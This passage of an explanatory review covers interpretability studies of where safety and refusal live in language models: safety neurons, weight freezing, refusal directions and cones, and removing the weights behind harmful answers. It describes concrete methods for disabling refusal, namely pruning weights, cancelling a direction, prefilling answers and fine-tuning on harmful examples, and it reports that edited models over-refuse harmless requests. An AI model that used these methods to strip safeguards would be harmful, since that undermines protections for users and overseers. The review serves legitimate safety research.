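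This result poses a problem for the subtraction argument. Zhao and colleagues describe no subtraction of shared neurons in this experiment, yet average ability fell only from 36.5 to 34.8. Evidently, a method that selects what matters for refusal doesn't have to damage the model severely, even without a correction for sharing. Still, the region wasn't wholly separate. When Zhao and colleagues later tried to protect safety during further training by using only neurons that don't also support basic language processing, they couldn't fully preserve it, which they attributed to a shortage of such neurons.

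They also found that the safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese mostly differed, typically overlapping by less than 30%. A single concern about harm shared across the whole model should depend less on language. This is some of the better evidence for the add-on reading, since safety training seems to have built a partly separate control for each language. It may also explain why safety training in English often transfers poorly to other languages.

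Removing part of a model can only show that the part is needed. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small part is enough. They took a model trained to follow instructions and a copy with additional safety training, and ranked the neurons outside the attention layers by how much their activations differed. Then they ran both models side by side and, at each new token, copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons from the safety-trained model into the other one. Copying about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total in the three models they tested, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance on a score of how harmful the answers were, while copying the same number of random neurons had no effect.

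These few neurons are enough to produce safe behaviour, but their copied activations already depend on the rest of the safety-trained model, which has processed the request through all its neurons before the researchers copy anything. The few neurons carry the model's decision to the output, so we can't infer from their number how much computation went into making it.

Chen and colleagues' training method left the original weights unchanged and could only turn existing neurons up or down. That was enough to make the models much safer, and the researchers conclude that these neurons already exist in base models and that safety training makes use of them. This favours the integration reading on whether the ingredients of safe behaviour existed before safety training. It doesn't show that ordinary safety training works the same way, because their method couldn't build anything new.

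Around 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. Copying the helpful model's activations for these neurons into the safe model made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Safety neurons overlapped much less with neurons for reasoning. The two kinds of training may share neurons because they push in opposite directions on the same choice. Helpful models answer, while safe models sometimes decline. That would fit Li and Kim's yes-or-no account, so the overlap doesn't necessarily show that safety is part of a broader character that is also helpful.

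The table compares the counts for Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues trained their own version, and the other teams used Meta's chat model.

| Study | Unit counted | Share of those units | What the researchers did | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | 2.41% | Removed them after subtracting those that ordinary tasks need | Attack success rose from 0 to 92% |
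| Wei and colleagues | Ranks of weight tables | At most 2.5% | Removed the part perpendicular to ordinary tasks | Attack success rose from 0 to about 70% |
| Li and Kim | Neurons and similar units | 1.3% | Removed those serving only safety | Attack success rose from 18% to 84%, or from 3% to 19% with a system prompt |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of weight tables | About 0.5% | Removed those active on every harmful request | Average attack success rose from 4% to 87% |
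| Chen and colleagues | Neurons outside the attention layers | 5.7% | Copied their activations into a model without safety training | Over 90% of the safety-trained model's score for harmless answers |

These percentages have different denominators and measure different things, so the drop from 5.7% to 0.5% is not a meaningful trend. All of them are small, but that favours the add-on reading only if the parts behind other abilities are larger.

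### Freezing the weights

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless examples often weakens refusal by accident. If refusal sits in a small region, freezing that region during fine-tuning should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing a growing share of the smaller model's weights, starting with those most important for refusal, and fine-tuning the rest on harmless examples. With nothing frozen, 50 examples raised attack success to 91%. With 67% of all the model's weights frozen, the same 50 examples still raised it to 85%.

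Freezing did lower attack success, from 53% to 23%, when the model was fine-tuned on only ten examples. This narrows the conflict with Li and Kim, who reported that freezing works. Li and Kim froze their safety-only units together with all the shared ones, about 72% of the Llama 2 model. Their fine-tuning also did much less damage. Judged by refusal phrases, it raised attack success from 0.2% to 5.3% without freezing and to 2.1% with it. In both experiments, freezing roughly 70% of the model cut the damage from mild fine-tuning by more than half. Only Wei and colleagues tried fine-tuning so strong that freezing no longer protected the model.

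Li and Kim tested whether freezing helps only because it leaves fewer weights to change. Other fine-tuning methods that train only a few weights weakened refusal more than ordinary fine-tuning did, which suggests that the choice of units to freeze matters. The benefit was smaller in Llama 3, where computing power limited how much they could freeze. On a harder set of requests, fine-tuning raised the rate of very harmful answers from 3% to 23%, and freezing reduced that only to about 19%.

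The freezing test is better evidence about fine-tuning than about the structure of refusal, because both readings can explain the result. If refusal is an add-on, training could create a route around the filter. If it is integrated, training could weaken the signal before it reaches the short link to the output, or override it afterwards. The test does rule out the idea that refusal can fail only in the 3%. Even when only a third of a 7-billion-weight model is left trainable, fine-tuning can still adjust more than two billion weights, which is plenty to change how the model answers.

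### Whether the region stays the same

A part of a model that is responsible for safety should be the same part whichever harmful requests researchers use to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten sets of requests and four published methods, including those of Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. For each method they found a region with each set of requests, then measured how far the ten regions R₁ to R₁₀ agreed:

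overlap = (number of units in all ten regions) / (number of units in at least one)

A perfectly stable method would score 1. The methods that select weights or neurons scored between 0.28 and 0.72. A third method, which looks for safety in a small set of extra weights trained on top of a base model, scored 0.39 and 0.45 on two models but only 0.01 on another. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the data.

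The scores understate how much the regions have in common, because a unit counts as shared only if it appears in all ten. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 are the same every time and 20 are unique to that set of requests. Any two regions then overlap by 80/120, or 0.67, but all ten together overlap by only 80/280, or 0.29. So the overlap can be as low as 0.29 even when 80% of each region is stable. Regions chosen at random would share almost nothing. For most of the methods, the results are therefore compatible with a real core surrounded by weights that vary with the requests, a possibility that Li and colleagues mention.

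The overlap after subtraction counts more strongly against the add-on reading. When Li and colleagues removed the units that ordinary tasks also need, the overlap fell to 0.15–0.37 for single weights and 0.14–0.19 for neurons. They subtracted the same units from all ten regions, so the overlap could fall only if the stable core contained a larger share of those units than the regions as a whole. In the example, if 50 of the 80 stable weights also serve ordinary tasks and none of the others do, subtraction leaves 30 stable weights out of 230, an overlap of 0.13. Shared units are therefore overrepresented in the most consistent part of the "safety region". If safety were a separate filter, removing them should have made it easier to see.

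Li and colleagues also built sets of requests about a single topic, such as drugs or cybercrime. With Wei and colleagues' methods, the more similar two topics were, the more their regions tended to overlap, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Each correlation rests on only ten pairs of topics, so some could be due to chance. With Zhao and colleagues' method, the correlation was weak. If safety training had taught only a choice between answering and refusing, the topic shouldn't matter much. Some dependence on topic fits better with detectors for particular dangers feeding a general refusal, although a filter with a long list of forbidden topics could produce it too.

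The fourth method in the comparison places safety in a block of neighbouring layers. In its first step, the models' activations for harmful and ordinary requests began to diverge at about the same depth with every set of requests. The second step is meant to find the exact edges of the block by strengthening or weakening layers and counting how often the model wrongly refuses harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published counts, and different sets of questions gave different edges. A model may well start to distinguish harmful requests at a predictable depth without having a safety module there.

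None of this contradicts the removal experiments. Li and colleagues measured how much the regions overlap, but didn't test whether removing a different region would stop refusal equally well. It might, because if refusal depends on a chain of steps, breaking any one of them would stop it, and removing any of many different sets of weights might break a step. They also cite a study in which disabling a single attention head increased the rate of harmful answers sixteenfold. It is therefore safer to say "a 3% region" than "the 3% region".

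By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that their safety neurons overlapped by more than 95% between five training runs, but those runs differed only in their random starting conditions. The results are consistent if the training data largely determines which neurons become safety neurons.

### Looking for a separate subspace

A safety component might also be spread across a model rather than confined to particular weights or neurons, just as a direction can involve thousands of neurons. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a component in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. Together, such directions form a subspace, in the way that a floor is a subspace of a room. They did the same with models they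 had trained only for safety.

They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and measured how much of each change lay in the supposed safety subspace. Both kinds of training put about as much of their change there as in a random subspace of the same size. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful training should have moved the models along it more than the mathematics training did. Still, keeping only the part of a change that lay in the subspace produced more mathematical skill after mathematics training, and more harmfulness after harmful training, than keeping an equally large part along random directions.

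Ponkshe and colleagues next trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then tried to remove the harm by deleting the part of the weight change that lay in the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but mathematical accuracy also fell, and by more than when they deleted random directions. When they compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training, harmful training and safety training were never the most similar pair. In the models trained only for safety, the change from safety training was most similar to the change from mathematics training. Activations were no easier to separate, since those for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

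The comparisons found no distinct safety subspace. This is strong evidence against a large part of the model being reserved for safety, but weaker evidence against a small one. The comparisons concentrate on the directions with the most change or activity, so a filter that occupied one little-changed, low-activity direction among thousands would barely affect them. Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction could be such a filter, so their finding is consistent with the comparisons.

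Training on mathematics and training on safety may use the same directions only because those directions have a large effect on anything the model writes, so their overlap doesn't show that the model's values are integrated. If they are, safety training should have more in common with training in honesty, fairness or concern for the user than with training in mathematics. Researchers could test this with Ponkshe and colleagues' method by replacing the mathematics problems with examples of those behaviours.

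## Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Removing refusal shows what a model does without it, but not whether alignment changed anything else. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the weights that help a model write harmful answers, set them to zero and checked what the model could still do. (Boyi Wei also led the 2024 experiment that removed refusal.) On the add-on reading, alignment only adds refusal, so an aligned model with refusal removed should produce harmful answers by the same means as a model without safety training.

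### Scores with a sign

The main experiments used three aligned models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. The researchers scored each weight w on harmful requests paired with harmful answers:

I(w) = average over x of w · ∂L(x)/∂w

This is the 2024 score with its sign kept, and L(x) is now the loss on the harmful answer. Setting w to zero changes that loss by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w. Suppose w is 0.02 and the derivative is −5. The score is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer becomes less likely, so this weight supports harmful answers. If the derivative were +5, the same weight would make harmful answers less likely. The 2024 formula gives 0.1 in both cases.

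The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except any that also ranked high for ordinary instructions. For this second ranking, the "preservation set", they ignored the sign of the score to protect every weight with a large influence on ordinary answers. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in the Llama model), compared with about 3% in the 2024 experiment.

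An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and relevant its information was, so gibberish scored near zero. To bypass refusal, the researchers began the model's answer for it, as if it had already agreed to help. In the hardest test, they also removed the weights behind refusal.

### How much harm disappeared, and at what cost

Removing the weights cut the harm score by 92 to 97% in the hardest test on requests from the same collection the researchers had used to find the weights. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most ten points. The effect was weaker on a separate collection, where the Llama model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 and the edited Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Overall, removal sharply reduced harm, but the Llama model and the larger Qwen model could still give some harmful answers. Harm also fell under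 five other kinds of attack, though by very different amounts.

Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of random weights, matched for size and position, had almost no effect on harm or ordinary ability. Removing the next-ranked group instead of the top one reduced harm by less, so the harm-producing weights have no sharp boundary. In the Llama model, removing the next-ranked group also damaged instruction following more, so some weights that support harmful answers evidently help the model follow instructions too.

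The edit reduced general performance only slightly. Trivia accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in the Llama model and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the smaller Qwen model, and scores on tests of reading and common sense fell by four or five points. But those tests would not detect damage close to the harmful topics, so Orgad and colleagues also asked for harmless financial advice. The Llama model refused 2.3% of these requests before the edit and 70.1% after it. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one now apologised first in 73% of cases.

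Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, found a similar trade-off with a different method. They removed about 3% of the weights of Mistral 7B, choosing those most active in unsafe answers relative to safe ones. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, while refusals of harmless requests doubled to 46% and a score for helpfulness in conversation dropped from 8.1 to 7.1 out of 10. They had decided in advance to stop at about 3%, so that figure doesn't measure how large the unsafe part is. The model's refusals of harmful requests also rose from 56% to 93%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from strengthening refusal rather than from disabling whatever produces the unsafe answers.

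### One mechanism for many harms

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model uses separate weights for each kind of harm. They identified weights using requests of one kind, such as malware, removed them, and tested the edited model on another kind, such as hate speech. They excluded any request that belonged to both. Removing the weights for one kind of harm substantially reduced all the others. The weights for different kinds of harm also overlapped with one another far more than with the weights for answering trivia questions.

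The results show that different kinds of harmful answers share something in the model, but it could be narrower than the unified concept of harmfulness that the researchers infer. A malware tutorial and a hateful speech have little content in common, yet an aligned model has learned to refuse both. The weights might therefore support compliance with forbidden requests on any topic. The financial results fit this narrower account, since developers train models to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. The finding that removing these weights only occasionally reduced the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training also fits.

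To check whether their method would isolate any ability it was applied to, the researchers tried it on factual knowledge. They scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and removed the weights that mattered most for answering them. Harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy in all three models, so the method hadn't separated the two abilities. The researchers take this as evidence that harmful generation has an unusually separate structure, which the add-on reading predicts for safety.

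The control is less decisive than it looks because harmful answers depend on factual recall, but not the reverse. A model needs facts to give a useful answer about poisons, so damaging factual recall should damage harmful answers even if the model handles harm in a separate place. A fairer comparison would use another narrow kind of writing, such as legal advice or love poetry. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities might be just as separable.

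### Few weights across many layers

A small number of weights can still be widely scattered. The researchers looked for the shortest run of neighbouring layers in which removing the selected weights worked about as well as removing them everywhere. Five to seven layers, or 11 to 16% of each model, were enough for refusal. For harmful answers, the weights had to be removed from half the layers in the Llama model, and in the Qwen models, removing them from even the best half of the layers worked much less well than removing them everywhere. The production of harmful answers, unlike refusal, doesn't resemble a gate at one point in the computation.

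Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, seem to have found the opposite. They took pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed in only a few words, and ran the harmful prompt while swapping in one component's activations from the harmless one. They measured how much closer this brought the model's prediction for the next token to its prediction for the harmless prompt:

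effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_swapped − P_harmless|

Each term is the distance between two sets of probabilities, so if swapping a component reduces the distance from 1.2 to 0.9, that component has an effect of 0.3. The effects were largest in the later layers, mainly in components other than attention. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises there and that a sparse set of neurons controls whether it occurs.

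The two results may be about different things. The next token after a prompt mostly shows whether the model will refuse or comply, while a harm score for a whole answer depends on everything the model writes afterwards. Later layers are also closer to the output, so changing them should affect the next-token prediction more. The evidence for a few gating neurons is weak, since small groups of neurons had tiny effects, with no significant peak in the later layers in most models. These findings would be just as likely if the gating were spread across many neurons.

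### Before and after alignment

The strongest challenge to the add-on reading comes from comparing models at different stages of training. Orgad and colleagues removed increasing numbers of weights from each model and recorded the largest reduction in harm they could get for a given loss of trivia accuracy. A model has high separability if its harmful answers can be removed with little loss of accuracy. With refusal still in place and accuracy allowed to fall by at most five points, they could cut harm by 92% in the aligned Llama model but by only 48% in its base model.

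The gap nearly vanished for Qwen, where the smaller base model reached 94% and the aligned one 96%. The researchers note that the Qwen base models already gave many refusals and warnings, and suspect that their pretraining data included examples of aligned behaviour. That is plausible, but it means the comparison of base and aligned models rests mainly on the other families. The researchers also had to use a different method to get harmful answers from base models, giving them the opening words of an aligned model's answer to continue.

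OLMo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developers published versions from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harm achieved with a loss of at most ten points of accuracy.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Refusal left in place | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47% | Not tested |
| Second stage of pretraining | 55% | Not tested |
| After training on long texts | 78% | Not tested |
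| After training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After training on preferences | 98% | 94% |
| After training on rewards | 99% | 96% |

After OLMo was trained on example answers, removing the weights seemed to reduce harmful answers, but most of the reduction disappeared when refusal was disabled. The removal had mainly strengthened refusal. After preference training, removing the weights reduced harmful answers even with refusal disabled. Mistral 7B, which had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembled the earlier OLMo version, with a reduction of only 40% once refusal was disabled. Orgad and colleagues infer from this pattern that alignment first adds a refusal mechanism and later reorganises the rest of the model, compressing the production of harmful answers into a small set of weights.

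The size of the effect depends heavily on how much accuracy loss is allowed. Under a stricter limit, which allowed a model to lose a tenth of its own accuracy, or about four and a half points, the last three versions of OLMo reached only 29%, 37% and 29%. Preference training showed no clear advantage until the researchers allowed a somewhat larger loss. The Llama model reached 96% under the same one-tenth limit.

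The amount of training is also a confounder. The preference-trained version had been through all of the earlier version's training plus another stage, which may have differed in more than its safety examples. Model size also seems to matter. Among aligned Qwen models, harmful answers were inseparable at 1.5 billion weights, separable with significant side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether preference training itself caused the change, and they call for a study that controls the training directly. Such a study could give two copies of one model equal amounts of preference training, with safety examples for only one.

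### Refusing, producing and recognising harm

Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one brain injury leaves a patient able to understand speech but not produce it, and another does the reverse. The two abilities then probably don't share a single mechanism. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and producing harmful answers. Removing the weights behind harmful answers raised the Llama model's refusal rate on direct harmful requests from 85% to 99%. When they instead removed the weights behind refusal, the model refused hardly any of these requests and wrote harmful answers fluently.

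Taken alone, this isn't surprising. Refusing and complying are alternatives, so weakening one should produce more of the other even if both depend on a single choice. A model that has lost both sets of weights is more informative. When asked how to poison someone's food, the Qwen model with both sets removed repeated a single letter instead of refusing or explaining. Something beyond the choice to refuse had stopped working, and the failure was specific to harmful answers, since answers to trivia questions stayed as coherent as before.

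The experiment also adds to the evidence that the number of weights found to be responsible for refusal depends on how they are selected. With a different selection rule, the researchers removed refusal using a set of weights about 2,600 times smaller than the one found by the 2024 method. Refusals in the Llama model fell to 6%, compared with 11% for the larger set, and the two sets had almost no weights in common.

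After the weights behind harmful answers were removed, the models could still mostly recognise and explain harm, although the researchers had to get around the models' refusals to find this out. The smaller Qwen model refused 91% of requests to judge whether something was harmful. When it had to answer, it still identified 90% of harmful requests, and the Llama model identified all of them. But the Llama model also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The quality of explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in the Llama model and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the Qwen model. The researchers describe these abilities as "largely preserved", which fits the Llama model's explanations better than its judgement of harmless requests.

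Removing refusal with the 2024 method did more damage to the Qwen model's explanations, lowering their score to 2.4. The model wrote fluent but absurd explanations of what was wrong with a request. It objected to hacking a government database because of spelling, and to a message encouraging suicide because the request supposedly contained a typo. If refusal were a separate filter, removing it shouldn't affect the model's grasp of why suicide or hacking is harmful. Some of the decline may be collateral damage, since removing the smaller set of refusal weights lowered the score only to 3.7.

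Attempts to remove recognition itself gave mixed results. In the Llama model, the researchers couldn't damage it without also damaging factual recall and coherence, which suggests that it draws on much of the model. In the Qwen model, they could damage it separately, and the model still refused 81% of harmful requests. This may not show that refusal works without recognition, because the edited model also answered "no" to every harmless request. It may have lost the ability to say "yes" in this format while still representing harm internally.

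### What alignment left behind the gate

Orgad and colleagues describe the removed weights as necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. A few tens of thousands of weights can't hold everything a model needs to write malware, and fine-tuning confirmed that the rest was still there. After training on only 30 harmful examples, the edited models regained much of their ability to answer harmful requests. Recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the right format but little substance. When asked to design a tool for generating fake reviews, one retrained model gave it a name and a one-sentence description, whereas the unedited model had listed the tool's features.

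These findings are evidence against the strict add-on reading, in which alignment training adds refusal and leaves everything behind it unchanged. If the OLMo comparison holds up, later alignment training changes how a model produces harmful answers, and the change remains even when the model no longer refuses.

Despite this change in organisation, the fully aligned models did not have lower harm scores than the others once they no longer refused. In the hardest test, before the researchers removed any of the harm-producing weights, the aligned models scored between 0.62 and 0.79. Mistral, which had no explicit safety training, scored 0.66, and OLMo scored 0.60 after training on example answers.

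Alignment may have given harmful answers a common route through the model without holding them back. The shared route would make these answers easier to remove together, but someone who disabled the model's refusals could still get as many of them as before. The integration reading also requires values that persist without refusal, which a score for harmful content could easily miss.

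## The refusal direction and what it responds to

Activations, unlike weights, change with every request, so researchers can use them to find out whether refusal responds to a request's wording, the harm the request might cause, or something closer to a general sense of right and wrong. Most of this work builds on the single direction that Arditi and colleagues described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

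### Estimating and cancelling a direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They recorded the activations just before the model began to answer, averaged them within each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the harmful average is the point (10, 5) and the harmless average is (7, 1). Then r is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. To find how far an activation lies along this direction, we multiply its coordinates by the matching coordinates of r̂ and add the results. The harmful average lies at 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10, and the harmless average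 at 5.

Cancelling the direction means subtracting this part from every activation x:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The harmful average becomes (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3). The harmless average becomes (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (4, −3), so the two averages are identical. Cancelling removes only the differences along the direction. Another harmful request at (14, 2) also lies 10 along it and moves to (8, −6), keeping whatever set it apart at right angles to r. Adding r instead moves the original harmless average exactly onto the original harmful one.

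This method picks up anything that separates the two sets on average, which could be danger, subject matter, tone or the model's upcoming refusal. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what happens when researchers change the direction, and not necessarily what the direction represents.

### What the single direction did

In Llama 3 8B, cancelling the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1% and the share of answers that a separate classifier labelled safe from 97% to 15%.

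The edited Llama model could still repeat a usual refusal phrase when asked, so cancelling the direction hadn't simply blocked those phrases. Given five requests and asked which it should reject, the model also picked the same three harmful ones as the original, but its reasons made little sense. Its reason for rejecting a request to explain how to make a petrol bomb was that the question was factual and not creative. This is only one example, but it resembles the absurd explanations that Orgad and colleagues got after removing the weights behind refusal.

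Removing the refusal direction barely changed scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. All 13 models scored lower on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama model rejected the premise, while the edited one suggested reasons for the secrecy. If refusal were strictly an add-on, removing it should not affect truthfulness. However, the drop may not reflect a wider loss of honesty, because correcting a user's premise is similar to refusing.

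The direction also wasn't the only thing that could make a model refuse. With it cancelled, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded 80% of the time without a system prompt, but only 23% of the time with the model's default system prompt, which asks for safe and ethical answers. The same prompt made little difference to the Qwen models that Arditi and colleagues tested. In Llama 2, at least, explicit instructions seem to cause refusals through a mechanism that doesn't depend entirely on this direction.

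### From one direction to a cone

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions based on their effects instead of by averaging. Adding a direction had to make refusal more likely, and cancelling it had to stop refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. The directions they found were more precise, and the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy from cancelling one was on average about 40% smaller than from cancelling a difference between averages. Some of the earlier damage to truthfulness therefore came from a rough estimate of the direction, although all seven models still lost some accuracy.

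The same approach found whole families of directions that control refusal. Each family forms a cone, which contains every mixture of a few basic directions b₁ to bₙ with no negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ ≥ 0

If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, and (0.6, 0.8) is a direction inside it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more directions in the cone had only a weak effect, especially in smaller models.

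Several refusal directions may not mean several mechanisms. If two directions are at right angles, cancelling one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers compute new activations from the altered ones. When the researchers cancelled a refusal direction at right angles to the original, the original also weakened in later layers, and cancelling the original weakened the other. They therefore proposed a stricter test, in which two directions count as independent only if cancelling either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer.

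Several directions passed this test, at least approximately. Each was less effective than the last, but their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, cancelling four of them together stopped more refusals than cancelling the original direction. The researchers also showed that the wording of a prompt alone can suppress one of these directions. However, they trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, which they warn may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

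This means refusal is more complicated than a single direction, but five dimensions is still very few in a space of thousands. The finding fits both readings, because a filter could have several independent parts, and widely represented values could be linked to refusal through just one direction.

### One control for many kinds of refusal

Models may also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a question is incomplete or when they are asked to taste food, which they can't do without a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each. They used the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma 2, most cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost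 at right angles. The directions for refusals based on safety or policy were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

Yet amplifying any of the 11 directions at high strength made Gemma 2 refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. One direction produced short statements of confusion, another produced reminders that the model isn't human, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or the law.

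Cancelling a direction had less uniform effects. When the researchers cancelled the safety direction, safety refusals largely stopped, but refusal rates in the four categories unrelated to safety were still about 30 to 50%. Cancelling a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories worked much more broadly, turning 70 to 87% of refusals into answers.

A small calculation shows how one control can sit on top of this richer structure. Suppose each kind of refusal has a direction dᵢ of length 1, with a shared part s and a part qᵢ of its own, all at right angles to one another:

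dᵢ = 0.71 s + 0.71 qᵢ

The cosine between any two of these directions is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, which is typical of the measured values. Adding any one of them increases the shared part, s, by 0.71. If s determines whether the model refuses and the part specific to each direction, qᵢ, affects how it phrases the refusal, then all 11 directions will raise the refusal rate equally, but the wording of the refusals will differ.

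Now suppose an activation equals d₂ and we cancel d₁. The result is d₂ − 0.5 d₁, which still contains 0.35 of s. This is half of the original shared signal, and it may be enough to trigger a refusal. Cancelling the average of all 11 directions instead removes the shared part completely. So amplifying one kind of refusal can be enough to control the rest, even though cancelling that kind isn't.

Joad and colleagues found a similar arrangement when they broke the activations down into features. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a long tail of others was specific to particular topics or styles.

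In one of their experiments, on a test set that pooled the different kinds of refusal, cancelling the safety direction turned only 14% of Llama 3 8B's refusals into answers. In 2024, cancelling a direction estimated in a similar way had almost eliminated that model's refusals. The outcome evidently depends a good deal on which requests researchers use and how they estimate the direction.

If the shared core also helps to produce replies such as "I don't understand", it can't represent only a concern about harm. It looks more like the general choice between answering and declining that Li and Kim described, which favours the add-on reading for this part of the mechanism. If the model's values affect refusal, they would have to do so by influencing the inputs to that choice.

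### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

One input to the refusal direction may be the harmfulness direction, which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (not the team that counted safety neurons) distinguished from it in 2025. According to *Minionese*, they found the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the marker tokens that follow. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two are also separable once the model has started its response.

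Orion Reblitz-Richardson extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The averages for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction, so the two groups hardly overlapped. The cosine between the harm direction and the later refusal direction was only 0.16.

The harm direction can affect more than refusal. Adding it to the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed the judgement in 33% of its replies. A similar effect in Llama 3.1 disappeared under a stricter control, so the evidence comes from one model.

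### Moral knowledge and refusal in OLMo 3

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is the most direct test of the two readings so far, because it examines whether refusal draws on a model's broader moral representations as well as on harm. The main experiments used OLMo 3, whose published training stages let researchers see when each representation appeared.

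Reblitz-Richardson compared morally loaded passages with neutral ones to find the moral representations. In a typical pair, one driver stops to help a fallen cyclist and another slows down for a traffic light. Three collections of stories, fables and everyday judgements gave three directions, which span a "moral subspace".

This subspace formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity to the final pretrained version was already 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. Training on example answers then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757, and the later stages of post-training left it there.

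The refusal direction was mostly new, with only a weak precursor in the base model. That precursor, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests, had a cosine of 0.155 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 81 degrees. Random directions with similar statistical properties would rarely have a cosine above 0.070, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. The precursor came no closer to the refusal direction during the last part of pretraining. Noisy estimates can't explain the low cosine, because directions estimated from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly.

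However, comparing 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the contrast, because 0.999 describes change within pretraining. The equivalent figure for change across post-training is 0.757. Reblitz-Richardson also averaged moral content over whole passages but measured refusal at a marker token just before the answer, and that token acquires its role in post-training. A model presumably understands very little after 1,000 steps, so the moral subspace may partly reflect vocabulary, although Reblitz-Richardson's earlier work found that early moral representations involve more than a collection of words.

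Evidence from other models suggests more continuity between base and chat versions. Arditi and colleagues found that in four of them, the chat model's refusal direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the base model. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In a small Qwen model and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction controlled refusal before and after chat training.

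Those base models may have picked up refusals from ChatGPT conversations in their pretraining text. LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, showed a contrary pattern. But one of the researchers added in the discussion under the post that Pythia 12B, which was also trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests. The model often wrote nonsense, so this is weak evidence of a developed refusal mechanism.

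Part of the conflict may come from the measurements. Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in a base model are 10 units apart. Along a direction whose cosine with the line between them is 0.155, they are 1.55 units apart. If activations normally vary by 0.5 units along that direction, it separates the two groups well despite being almost at right angles to the line. A new refusal direction can therefore respond to a distinction that the base model already makes.

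Removing refusal from OLMo 3 had little effect on its moral judgement. The refusal rate on one set of requests fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on 48 moral questions fell from 75% to 73%, a difference of one question. In another comparison, refusals fell from 57.5% to zero and accuracy rose to 79%. So this model's ability to judge right and wrong doesn't depend on refusal, though that ability isn't the same as having values.

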